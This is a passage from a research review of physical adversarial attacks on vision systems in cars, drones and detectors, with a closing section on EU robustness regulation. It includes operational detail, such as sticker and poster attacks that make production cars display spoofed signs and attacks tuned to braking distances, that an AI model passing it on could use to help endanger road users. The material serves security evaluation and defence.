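Some researchers doubt that anyone would carry out such an attack. Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that people who study an attack for security reasons should give at least one convincing example of a situation where it matters. Stop-sign stickers are hard to justify this way, because somebody who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or take it down, which requires no knowledge of neural networks and also affects human drivers.

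Apruzzese and colleagues also argued that "Real attackers don't compute gradients". According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they worked with industry and couldn't identify a real attacker who computed them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about systems that detect intruders in computer networks. Outsiders normally can't see inside such a system, and simple changes made without any knowledge of it are more practical. This evidence comes from computer security, so it applies only indirectly to road signs.

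Eykholt and colleagues give two reasons for studying attackers who know the whole network. An attacker might reconstruct a close copy of it from a vehicle, and a defence should be tested against the strongest attacker before anyone relies on it. People may be less likely to report stickers than a bag over the sign, because they can still read the sign and are used to graffiti. This advantage shrinks as the stickers grow, and the patches that worked best on REAP-S were very large.

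An attacker can also work without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one, but otherwise follows the same strategy as a gradient attack. Square Attack, part of the RobustBench procedure, does something similar with images. The lack of known gradient attacks is a good reason to think they are rare at present, but it doesn't show that a network would withstand a patient attacker who can see only its outputs.

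If crude attacks are the most likely, a test should include covered, missing and dirty signs, as well as ordinary stickers of the same size as the adversarial ones. If the ordinary stickers cause nearly as many errors, the network is failing mainly because part of the sign is hidden, and the adversarial design adds little. If the aim is to find the worst case, the test also needs an attack designed with full knowledge of the network.

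The success rate can vary severalfold depending on what the patch was designed to attack. Against patch-trained Faster R-CNN on REAP-S, a small patch designed for one sign succeeded 16.0% of the time. A patch designed for a whole class of signs succeeded 5.1% of the time, and one designed for a different detector, ordinary YOLOF, succeeded 3.2% of the time. All of these figures are for single pictures. A car's camera photographs a sign many times, and the car may combine the camera's reading with a map, so later researchers tested production cars.

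## Sign attacks tested on four commercial cars

Many new cars have traffic-sign recognition, which reads road signs through a camera and shows them to the driver or passes them to the driver-assistance software. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Ningfei Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, tested whether published attacks on stop signs and speed-limit signs work on four such cars. The attacks failed in 28 of the 30 combinations of attack, car and sign.

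Earlier reports had been more alarming. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) described the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition and reported that it worked consistently in real driving. In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Jia, Lu and colleagues presented FTE, an attack designed against the detector YOLO v5 that also succeeded on one unnamed commercial car. But success on one car doesn't show how many others have the same weakness.

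### Two successes in 30 combinations

The Irvine team tested three published attacks meant to hide a sign, including FTE. Outsiders don't know which network a commercial car uses, so the team designed a version of each attack for each of two surrogate networks, whose internals are public, and relied on the pattern also working on the car. They tried the six versions on five pairs of car and sign, with three runs each. The cars started about 50 metres from the sign and drove towards it at 5 mph (8 km/h) in sunlight.

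Only two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) succeeded, while the attacks averaged a 51.6% success rate in the papers that introduced them. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car, and both worked in all three runs. FTE failed on all four cars. The two percentages aren't fully comparable, because the original papers mostly scored the attacks frame by frame on networks alone, but that difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

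The two successes still matter because carmakers sell a single model in large numbers. The attack is also cheap. Wang said that anyone with a colour printer, a computer with a graphics card and free software could make the stickers (UC Irvine, 2025).

### Cars that remember signs

One likely reason for the failures is that most of the cars remember a sign after detecting it. The team let each car detect a sign and then hid the sign from the camera. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position, even when it had been out of sight for 60 seconds. The team calls this spatial memorisation. It is useful in traffic when a lorry blocks the view of a sign that still applies.

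Memory makes hiding a sign harder and inventing one easier. To hide a sign, an attack has to work every time the car tries to detect it, because one detection is enough for the car to remember it. To spoof a sign (make the car detect one that isn't there), the attack has to work only once. Suppose that an attack works with probability p at each of k moments, and that the moments are independent. Then

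chance of hiding = p^k,

chance of spoofing = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With ten moments, the same p gives very different results:

| Success at each moment | Hiding a sign | Spoofing a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | almost 100% |

Treating the ten moments as independent is a simplification, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical and an attack that works in one will usually work in the next. If all ten moments succeeded or failed together, the chances of hiding and spoofing would both equal p. A real car will fall somewhere between this case and full independence.

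Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed, because every attack also failed on the one car without it. The car that failed to detect its stop sign did have memory, so the two patterns that hid the sign must have worked at every detection moment in every run. Poor transfer from the surrogate networks may explain many of the other failures, but the team couldn't inspect the cars' software to find out.

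### Success rates for a whole approach

An attack's success usually changes with distance, so the team's own metrics divide the approach into stretches. Let d be the length of the approach, n the number of equal stretches, v the car's speed and t the time between detection moments. Each stretch then contains d/(nvt) moments. If pᵢ is the attack's success rate in stretch i, the system-level rates for hiding attacks (SysHA) and for appearing, or spoofing, attacks (SysAA) are

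SysHA = Πᵢ pᵢ^(d/(nvt)),

SysAA = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(d/(nvt)),

where Π means that the terms for all the stretches are multiplied together. With at least one moment in each stretch, SysHA can't be higher than the attack's average success rate, and SysAA can't be lower.

The revision can be drastic. An earlier study from the same group, by Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, includes detection rates for a printed stop sign with the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, an attack known as RP2. The detector YOLO v2 missed the sign in these shares of video frames:

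| Distance | Frames in which YOLO v2 missed the sign |
|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 41.8% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% |
| 25–45 m | 100% |

The average over nine stretches (the last row covers four of them) is 71.2%. With just one detection moment per stretch, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is

0.418 · 0.100 · 0.238 · 0.654 · 0.999 = 0.0065,

or less than 1%. A car with memory would therefore almost always detect this sign, mostly because the attack is so weak between 5 and 15 metres.

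### Speed, weather and attacks tuned to the car

The exponent also depends on driving speed. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph and about three seconds at 35 mph. If it tried to detect the sign once a second, an attack that works 80% of the time on each attempt would hide the sign for the whole approach with a probability of 0.8²², or 0.7%, at the lower speed and 0.8³, or 51%, at the higher one. Real cars check more often, but the slower approach still gives them about seven times as many chances. Testing at 5 mph therefore made it harder to hide the sign, and 6.67% may understate the hiding attacks' success at normal speeds.

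All the tests took place in bright sun, at 25,000 to 30,000 lux, so they don't cover night or rain. The team also didn't test attacks that make a car mistake one sign for another.

The most important omission is an attacker who tests patterns on the car itself. Somebody could rent the same model, try dozens of patterns on an empty road and keep whichever one hides the sign. The 28 failures show that patterns designed for other networks transfer poorly to these cars, which is much less reassuring than if direct attacks on each car had failed.

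### Spoofed signs on two production cars

If memory helps spoofing, spoofing attacks should do much better on real cars, and a later study found that they can. That study, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* by Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), shares two authors with the four-car study. Its method, DiffSign, uses a text-to-image generator to design posters that look like graffiti or advertising but that sign-recognition networks label as road signs.

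The team drove two production cars past 60 by 60 centimetre posters, ten times in each scenario, on a sunny afternoon. A person in the back seat watched the dashboard and central screen. In 97% of the runs, the car displayed the attacker's sign, either a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning for children crossing. After every run, the team moved the car away and made sure its memory had cleared, so that one success couldn't count twice.

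Memory explains only part of the difference between 97% and 6.67%, because the cars were different and DiffSign patterns carry over unusually well from one detector to another. In a digital test on eight detectors, they had an average success rate of 82.7%. An older spoofing attack, SIB, reached 98.6% on the network it was designed for but no more than 20.4% on any other. In a separate outdoor test, DiffSign's stop-sign poster fooled the detector YOLO v4 in 64% of frames averaged over all distances, but it worked every time within 10 metres. For a car with memory, that would make the system-level success rate 100%.

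Ma and colleagues didn't test the cars at night, so the attack's success then is less certain. Outdoors, the stop-sign poster fooled a network in 85.4% of frames in sun and 47.8% at night. They argue that a car's memory could turn even the lower rate into complete success. The formula for spoofing supports this, since at 47.8% the chance of at least one success in ten independent moments is more than 99%.

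Ma and colleagues tested braking only in a simulator, where DiffSign made the vehicle stop in all ten runs and three older attacks never did. They attribute the difference to range, since the SIB poster only became effective at about 15 metres, too late to influence the vehicle's decision. A single detection may therefore be enough to display a false sign on the dashboard, but making the car brake may take more detections or earlier ones.

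Human observers might notice the posters. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought that a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, and only 41% thought it likely to appear in daily life.

### Missed frames and missed stops

The 2023 study had already tested how hiding attacks affect braking. Wang and colleagues printed stop signs with existing attack patterns, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and measured how often four detectors missed them. They then simulated ten drives at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, dropping detections at the measured rates. The simulated vehicle included the rest of a driving system, such as object tracking, path planning and brake control. It never ran past the stop line, even though the attacks made the detectors miss the sign in about 45% of frames on average.

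The frame scores were misleading even as measures of the detectors, because they give equal weight to each stretch of road out to 45 metres and most of the detectors miss a distant sign even when it is unaltered. The second column of figures below is based on the published detection rates for unaltered signs.

| Attack and detector | Attacked sign missed | Unaltered sign missed | Runs past the stop line |
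|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 66.4% | 0% |
| SIB, YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 44.5% | 0% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 44.5% | 0% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0.0% | 0% |

The RP2 stickers therefore raised YOLO v2's miss rate by only about five percentage points. On average, four fifths of the attacks' apparent successes would have occurred with a plain sign.

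The tracking software protected the vehicle close to the sign, where a miss would matter. A tracker drops an object only after a set number of consecutive misses, which is five in Autoware, an open-source driving system. At 30 mph the vehicle needed about 15 metres to stop, and between 15 and 20 metres YOLO v3 still detected the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames. If misses are independent, the chance of five in a row is 0.096⁵, or about eight in a million. Autoware keeps a detected sign for much less time than the commercial cars do, but the effect is similar.

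The simulator probably makes the vehicle look safer than it is, because dropping each detection at random makes long runs of misses rare. On a real road, glare or an awkward angle can affect many frames in a row. The result also depends on how hard the vehicle brakes. At 35 mph, the original FTE attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in half of the runs with Autoware's tracking and gentle braking of 3.4 m/s², but in none with braking of 6 m/s². Stopping from that speed with gentle braking takes about 36 metres. YOLO v5 usually misses even an unaltered sign at that distance, so the attack may not have caused all of those violations.

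These results suggest that a test without physical attacks can overstate a network's robustness. But testing only the network against those attacks can make the car seem more vulnerable than it is, because the score leaves out the memory, tracking and braking that determine what the car does.

### Attacks designed for the whole vehicle

Wang and colleagues showed how much it helps an attacker to also take the rest of the vehicle into account. They changed two things about the older attacks, which had been trained equally on signs of all sizes.

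The first change matches the sign sizes used in training the attack to those a camera records as a car approaches a sign. A sign of width L at distance D has a width of s = L · f / D in the picture, where f is the camera's focal length. At constant speed, the number of frames the camera records at each size is proportional to 1/s². The sign takes about nine times as many frames to grow from 30 to 40 pixels as from 100 to 110, so the new attack is trained mostly on small, distant signs.

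The second change limits the attack to distances that can affect the outcome. Hiding the sign doesn't help the attacker when the car is too close to stop before the line or too far away for the detector to find the sign anyway.

Together, the changes raised the stop-line violation rate by around 70 percentage points on average. For FTE against YOLO v5, the share of frames with a missed sign rose from 41.0% to 62.3%, while violations at 35 mph rose from 0% to 100%. At 25 mph, the attack caused violations in only 10% of runs even after a further adjustment, because the car could stop in a shorter distance and the pattern still worked poorly close up. A modest rise in the share of missed frames can therefore make a harmless attack dangerous if it occurs at the right distance.

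### When other parts of the car overrule the network

Wong, Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2025) found a similar gap between networks and vehicles for other kinds of attack. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, they tested patches on three complete driving programs, TCP, NEAT and Rails, in the CARLA driving simulator. The attacker knew the network in each program but not the rest of its software.

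Patches designed to stop the vehicle worked on all three. Patches designed to steer it off course misled the networks in TCP and NEAT, but both vehicles stayed on their route. These networks predict a path, and a separate controller turns it into steering commands. In both programs, if the path points too far from the next GPS target, the vehicle steers towards the target instead.

When Wong and colleagues switched off this GPS rule, the steering attack succeeded on TCP but still failed on NEAT, probably because of the controller. They calculated that the rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. The rule didn't protect against the stopping attack, because a vehicle that stops in the road isn't heading in the wrong direction.

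These are research programs from 2021 and 2022, and the simulation made the attack easier in one respect because the team turned off the lighting effects on the patches. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the 2023 stop-sign study as a reason to test on real hardware in a closed loop, where the vehicle's movements determine what its camera records next. It also cites a steering attack by Sato and colleagues that did affect a whole system. They showed that a patch on the road surface can make a car using automated lane centring, which keeps it between the lane markings, leave its lane before the driver has time to react.

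## Patches measured across viewpoints and distances: AdvScene

A printed patch can fool a network from one spot and fail a few steps away, so a single success rate is a poor measure of the danger it poses in a particular place. None of the usual tests fully measures that danger. A photograph captures a printed patch in real light, but from only one position. Researchers can paste a digital patch into a picture at any size or angle, but the flat overlay may show its full pattern where a camera would see a real patch almost edge-on. In a driving simulator they can move the camera freely, but the streets may not match any real place.

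Yuan and Zhang (2026) set out in *AdvScene* to combine the strengths of these tests. Their software, presented that May, builds a three-dimensional copy of a real scene from photographs, attaches a patch to an object in it and tests a network on pictures from many virtual camera positions.

### From photographs to a scene with a patch in it

The software first models the scene by Gaussian splatting, which represents it as a cloud of soft, coloured blobs. Each blob has a position, size, shape and opacity, and the software adjusts these properties until the cloud reproduces ordinary photographs of the scene. It can then draw the scene from other viewpoints.

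Next, Yuan and Zhang choose one position, the anchor view, and use an existing attack method to design a patch that works from there. By default the patch covers 20% of the object. It then stays fixed, as a printed patch would.

Placing the patch in the 3D scene is difficult because the only picture of the patched object is the one from the anchor view. Many arrangements of blobs would reproduce that picture, including one in which the patch hovers in front of the object and slides off it as soon as the camera moves. AdvScene recolours the blobs already on the object's surface and adds small new ones for the fine detail of the pattern. It then adjusts them to reduce a total penalty, whose first term measures the mismatch inside the patch:

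L_patch = Σₚ M(p) · |I(p) − I*(p)| / Σₚ M(p).

Here I is the picture drawn from the 3D scene at the anchor view, I* is the picture the attack method produced, and M(p) is 1 for pixels inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. Other terms penalise changes outside the patch, in the anchor view and in several other views. They also penalise movement of the new blobs away from the object's surface.

Finally, the software draws the scene from each chosen camera position, with and without the patch, and records whether the network makes the error the attacker wanted.

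### The operational envelope

Yuan and Zhang call the region in which a patch works its operational envelope. Let θ describe one viewing condition. It consists of nine numbers: three for the direction in which the camera points, three for its position relative to the object, and three for the zoom and the sideways and vertical shift of the picture. Let S(θ) be 1 if the attack succeeds under that condition and 0 if it fails. If Θ is the set of all conditions of interest, the envelope is

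E = {θ ∈ Θ : S(θ) = 1}.

The number of pixels a small flat patch fills is roughly proportional to cos φ / d², where d is its distance from the camera and φ is the angle away from a straight-on view. The table gives this number as a share of the pixels the patch fills when viewed straight on from one metre.

| Distance | 0° | 30° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 100% | 87% | 50% |
| 2 m | 25% | 22% | 13% |
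| 3 m | 11% | 10% | 6% |

If a patch works whenever it keeps at least a fifth of these pixels, its envelope on this grid contains five of the nine conditions: all three angles at one metre, and 0° and 30° at two metres. Real envelopes are less regular because the background and the network also affect whether a patch works. AdvScene therefore samples many conditions and reports the success rate within each range.

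### Checking AdvScene against printed patches

Yuan and Zhang compared AdvScene with photographs of seven real objects: three traffic signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. Each scene had about 305 pictures on average. For each photograph of an object with its printed patch, they estimated the camera's position and rendered the AdvScene version from the same position. They also tried the usual shortcut of warping the digital patch to match the view and pasting it onto a picture of the clean scene. The network was the vision transformer they had designed the patches against, and an attack succeeded if the network gave the label the attacker had chosen.

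| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Pasted patch | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m | 45° or more | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
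| 3 m or more | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
| All | All | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

Agreement here is 100% minus the difference between two success rates. Over all the pictures, AdvScene's agreement with the printed patches is 99.30% and pasting's is 93.54%. These totals make pasting look better than it is, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Pasting predicted success in 59.9% of the close, steep views, where the printed patch almost never worked, but it underestimated the attack's success rate in six of the eight ranges. With all eight ranges weighted equally, the average error is 19 percentage points for pasting and about six for AdvScene.

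The 99.30% compares overall success rates, so it doesn't mean that AdvScene gives the right answer for 99.3% of individual pictures. Two methods that each record 45 successes in 100 pictures agree perfectly by this measure, even if the successes fall on entirely different pictures and the methods give the same result on only ten.

AdvScene also overestimates the attack by 15 to 17 points at distances of three metres or more. Yuan and Zhang suspect that small errors in the 3D model or the estimated camera position matter more when the object fills few pixels. They base their main conclusions on shorter distances.

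At one to three metres, the printed patches worked better from steep angles than from straight ahead, which doesn't fit the simple geometry. This may be because the seven objects don't contribute equally to every range, so an easy target may dominate one range. For the same reason, the result at close, steep angles may not hold for patches in general.

### Results from 59 object scenes and 28 driving scenes

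With no further printing, Yuan and Zhang then tested patches in 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of everyday objects filmed from many sides, and 28 scenes with traffic signs from Waymo's driving recordings. They drew 2,457 views of each scene. Networks misread some awkward views even without a patch, so for most of the attacks they subtracted these errors:

attack gain = error rate with the patch − error rate without it.

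In the CO3D scenes, attacks aimed at a particular wrong label succeeded most often near the anchor view and much less often once the camera moved, turned or zoomed out. Rotating the camera about its line of sight mattered less, since this leaves the visible size of the patch nearly unchanged. Attacks that needed only any wrong label or a missed detection worked over a wider range but also weakened away from the anchor view. Larger patches succeeded more often but still failed at unfavourable distances and angles. Round and square patches worked over similar ranges of distance and angle.

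Surprisingly, the envelope stayed almost the same when Yuan and Zhang penalised large pixel changes, as measured by the ℓ2 norm. Designing the patch for a range of views, using expectation over transformation, had a much larger effect. Patches designed for the anchor view alone almost never worked from other views.

The envelopes in driving scenes were asymmetric. A car passes a roadside sign on one side, so moving the camera in one direction can turn the sign away from the camera or push it to the edge of the picture. The two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, also reacted differently to the same changes of view, so detectors with similar results at the anchor view may have quite different weaknesses along the road.

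The driving results are less certain than the results for nearby objects. The check against printed patches used a classifier, not a detector, and a car usually sees signs from more than three metres away. The views also mainly change one of the nine numbers at a time, with 91 values for each number and three slightly varied versions of each value. They therefore give little information about a camera that is both farther away and off to one side, which is common on a road.

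AdvScene handles only flat patches attached to a surface, in mostly static scenes. It doesn't vary shadows, weather, motion blur or printing flaws, and it tests only the network, not the vehicle's response.

### Cardboard people and a patch on a screen

In a laboratory, researchers can use a real camera and control most other conditions. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, tested patches meant to hide a person from a detector. They used life-sized cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities because a live volunteer's pose would vary between tests. They displayed the patches on a screen so that they could change them without moving anything else. They filmed from 2 to 9 metres away, from up to 45 degrees to either side and from up to 20 degrees above or below. For comparison, they also tested a black screen and a screen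 of random noise.

The patches generally weakened with distance, but their effect varied widely between neighbouring positions. The results only roughly matched Bagley and colleagues' expectation that the patches would work best from straight ahead and steadily worse towards the sides. The detector also became less confident about distant people when the screen was black, so the patches caused only part of the drop in confidence.

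Showing the patches on a screen makes the comparison between them fairer, but it leaves out the losses from printing and keeps each patch flat and fixed in place. In less controlled tests with real people, the patches usually failed to hide a person who moved or turned.

Bagley and colleagues designed the patches for YOLOv2 but also tried them on other detectors. In digital tests, one patch lowered YOLOv2's average precision, a combined score for finding people and avoiding false detections, from 100% to 16.3%, but lowered Faster R-CNN's only to 71.1%. They ran physical tests on other detectors too, but write that the results were "not good enough to be reported". Those results would have been useful, because real attackers often won't know which detector a camera uses. If other teams also leave out failures, the published success rates for attacks on detectors the patches weren't designed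 for will be too high.

A later study of printed patches worn by people, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), covers a narrower range. The patches worked best from straight ahead and at 1 to 1.5 metres, which is closer than many security cameras are to the people they film. The study describes the patches' success at 30 degrees to either side as acceptable.

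### Printed patches seen from the air

Distance matters even more from the air, where a whole car may fill only a few dozen pixels. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (June 2026) compared a patch about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on a car's roof with three long strips laid around the car. They filmed three cars from a height of about 40 metres, and from a drone at about 60 metres. The table shows how much the patches lowered the YOLOv3 detector's confidence that a vehicle was present.

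| Patch | Digital test | Printed, from 40 m | Printed, from 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 73% | 66–80% | 25–79% |
| Strips around the car | 86% | 25–57% | – |

The two kinds of test calculate the reduction slightly differently, but the ranking clearly reverses. Woo and Lee think the strips depend on exact placement relative to the car and its surroundings, which is much harder to control on a street than in a digital picture. The roof patch moves with the car and stays visible. A developer who relied on the digital test would have defended against the wrong patch first.

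The printed tests compared patched cars only with bare ones, so they don't show how much of the effect comes from the design of the pattern. In the digital test, a random pattern on the roof lowered the detector's mean average precision from 56.2% to 20.0%, and the designed pattern lowered it to 6.0%. The drop from the random pattern was almost three quarters as large as the drop from the designed one. The printed tests' sample of 7,351 frames is also smaller than it looks, because at 25 frames per second it amounts to about five minutes of video.

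*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) addresses this problem by comparing each attack with an ordinary decal of the same size. Across four detectors in simulation, the adversarial decals succeeded in 2.9% to 6.8% of cases and the ordinary ones in 1.1% to 4.9%. Between half and nine tenths of the apparent success therefore came simply from having a decal on the vehicle.

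Their simulation also shows how quickly a patch can lose its effect as the camera gets higher. The figures below are for SegFormer-B0, a network that labels every pixel of an image, with cameras looking almost straight down.

| Height | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 69.1% |
| 30–40 m | 18.2% |
| 40–50 m | 6.7% |
| 50–63 m | 3.6% |

Over all heights, success fell from 28.9% within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees.

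In September 2026 they reported a physical test of the same design. They stuck printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from above, choosing the distances so that the models appeared as large as real vehicles would from the air. Of 24 pairs of pictures with and without the decal, 21 matched the simulated range of heights, and the attack failed in all 21. If each attempt has the same chance p of success, n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that the test can't rule out:

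p = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 13.3%.

The simulation predicted 12.1%, which is within this limit, so the test doesn't show a gap between simulated and real attacks. By the same formula, 24 failures would have been just enough to exclude the prediction. But the formula assumes independent attempts, and the 21 pairs come from only seven camera positions. If pictures from the same position always gave the same result, the limit would be 35%. The one physical success came from a pair that the team had excluded because the camera was closer than the simulated range.

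Shrestha and colleagues cite Woo and Lee's work as independent evidence that patches lose much of their effect after printing. The results for the strips support this, but the roof patch was about as effective in print at 40 metres as it had been digitally. The loss from printing seems to depend heavily on the patch's placement and the camera's view of it, so reducing all digital results by the same proportion would be misleading.

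In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) are more confident that attacks survive printing. Their method, AdvAD, designs one patch against two detectors at once, and they say it "consistently achieves high attack success rates" in physical tests. They support this with example pictures of vehicles and people, but give no success rate or number of trials.

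AdvAD's digital results are better documented. On the detector SSD, which wasn't used to design the patch, mean average precision was 32.1% with the AdvAD patch and 52.1% with a plain white one. This is good evidence that the attack transfers to one other detector, but it doesn't establish how the patch performs once printed.

### Depth errors that begin in a stereo camera

Some attacks exploit the way a camera measures a scene, so a test that starts with a finished picture misses them. A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. Software finds the same point in both pictures and calculates its distance from the sideways shift between them:

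Z = f · B / s,

where Z is the distance, B is the gap between the lenses, f is the focal length in pixels and s is the shift in pixels. With a gap of 12 centimetres and a focal length of 700 pixels, a shift of six pixels means that an object is 14 metres away. If the software matches the wrong points and finds a shift of three pixels, it puts the object at 28 metres.

*DoubleStar* (2021) had already made stereo cameras report a nearby obstacle that wasn't there. *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) found that simple repeating patterns could change the measured distance of real obstacles. With the ZED2, a popular commercial stereo camera, the patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer, though typical errors may be much smaller. The weakness also affected a second commercial camera, two standard matching algorithms, three neural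 networks and a system that combines stereo images with lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

In a driving test, an attack lasting half a second triggered emergency braking in a widely used automated-driving framework. The team also showed that the attack could work at speeds of up to 40 km/h, but only tested this in a simulator. At that speed, a car travels about 5.6 metres in half a second. A false alarm that short could still cause a collision if the car behind is following closely.

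Xing, Cao and colleagues found in *DepthVanish* that simple repeated textures misled stereo systems in digital tests but performed poorly as physical patches. Bhupathiraju and colleagues projected their patterns onto the back of a vehicle in the driving test, so the difference in results may come from how the teams made and displayed their patterns.

Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, says in the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) that these errors can also occur naturally, which makes them a safety problem even without an attacker. The stripes of a fence, for example, can make the software estimate the wrong distance. Existing defences didn't work, so the team changed the depth software to recognise ambiguous repeated patterns and reject the wrong distances.

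A dataset of single pictures can't contain these errors because it has no second view to match. Bhupathiraju and colleagues trace the errors to how stereo cameras sample the scene into pixels and to the calibration that aligns the two pictures. A dataset of stereo pairs could preserve the errors of the camera that recorded it, but a camera with different sampling or calibration might make different ones. AdvScene has the same limitation, since it renders ordinary colour pictures without sensor-specific processing. To find out how a particular stereo camera handles a striped fence, a developer has to test the camera in front of one or simulate both the camera and the fence.

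## What regulators and car-safety testers require

European law will require the makers of some vision systems to make them robust, but not before December 2027, and the standards meant to define "robust" are unfinished. International standards describe how to run a robustness test but let the tester set the pass mark. Europe's main car-safety rating has done the most in practice, with tests that vary glare, clutter and position. The law and the international standards also address deliberate attacks, but mostly altered inputs to a network rather than stickers or posters in the street.

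### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, sets its strictest technical requirements for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product (Annex I) or because people use it in a sensitive area such as biometrics or law enforcement (Annex III). The requirements apply mainly to the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that they also apply to providers based outside the EU.

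Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The provider must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions. The system must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its environment. A separate paragraph on attacks requires measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate".

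This division roughly matches the one between accidental and deliberate causes of error. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that research on non-adversarial robustness often deals with distribution shift. Fog on a lens or a new hospital's staining method would therefore most naturally fall under Article 15's paragraph on errors and the environment, although the article names neither corruption nor distribution shift. An adversarial sticker would fall under the paragraph on attacks, because the article describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model err and sets no limit on the size of the change.

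Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds, so a provider whose network has an adversarial accuracy of 70% can't tell from the text whether that is appropriate. The article also allows providers to achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans, so a weak network inside a well-protected product could comply. That is sensible, given how much tracking and memory can change what a car does after its network misses a sign.

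Cars are largely outside Article 15. The 2024 Act leaves them to the EU's separate vehicle-approval laws. When lawmakers add rules on AI to those laws, they must bring them into line with the Act's requirements. The stop-sign experiments are therefore not a good example of the products Article 15 will affect first.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, dated 8 July 2026 and published on 24 July, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page. The regulation also narrows what counts as a safety component, excluding, for example, a camera that only checks products for defects unrelated to safety.

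### The missing European standards

Companies normally learn what a broad legal duty means in practice from harmonised standards. If a provider follows one listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the matching legal requirement. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for such standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. By then they had produced one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The July amendment gives the delay as one reason for easing the timetable.

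Robustness standards are among the least advanced. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page of DIN, the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for the projects on a robustness standard, EN 18229-5, and a companion standard on accuracy. That is two days after the Annex III rules would have taken effect under the original timetable. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, lists a standard on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems as under development in July.

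Work on attacks is further along. CEN-CENELEC released *prEN 18282*, a draft cybersecurity standard, for comment in May 2026 and plans to publish it in January 2027. It has clauses on choosing relevant adversarial attacks, what to assume the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria. These are the main parts of a threat model, and many published robustness scores come without a clear account of all three.

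A provider who reads only the draft's definition of an adversarial example, though, could test digital noise and skip physical attacks. The draft defines the term as an input with a "small perturbation" and gives artificial noise as an example. It's unclear whether that includes a sticker, which changes a few pixels a lot. The draft separately defines model evasion as an attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, which would cover the sticker.

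### What ISO/IEC 24029 asks a tester to do

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029. It has three parts, one of which is still a draft.

| Part | Status | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| 1, overview | Technical report, 2021 | States goals and metrics, plans and runs tests, then decides whether the network met the goals |
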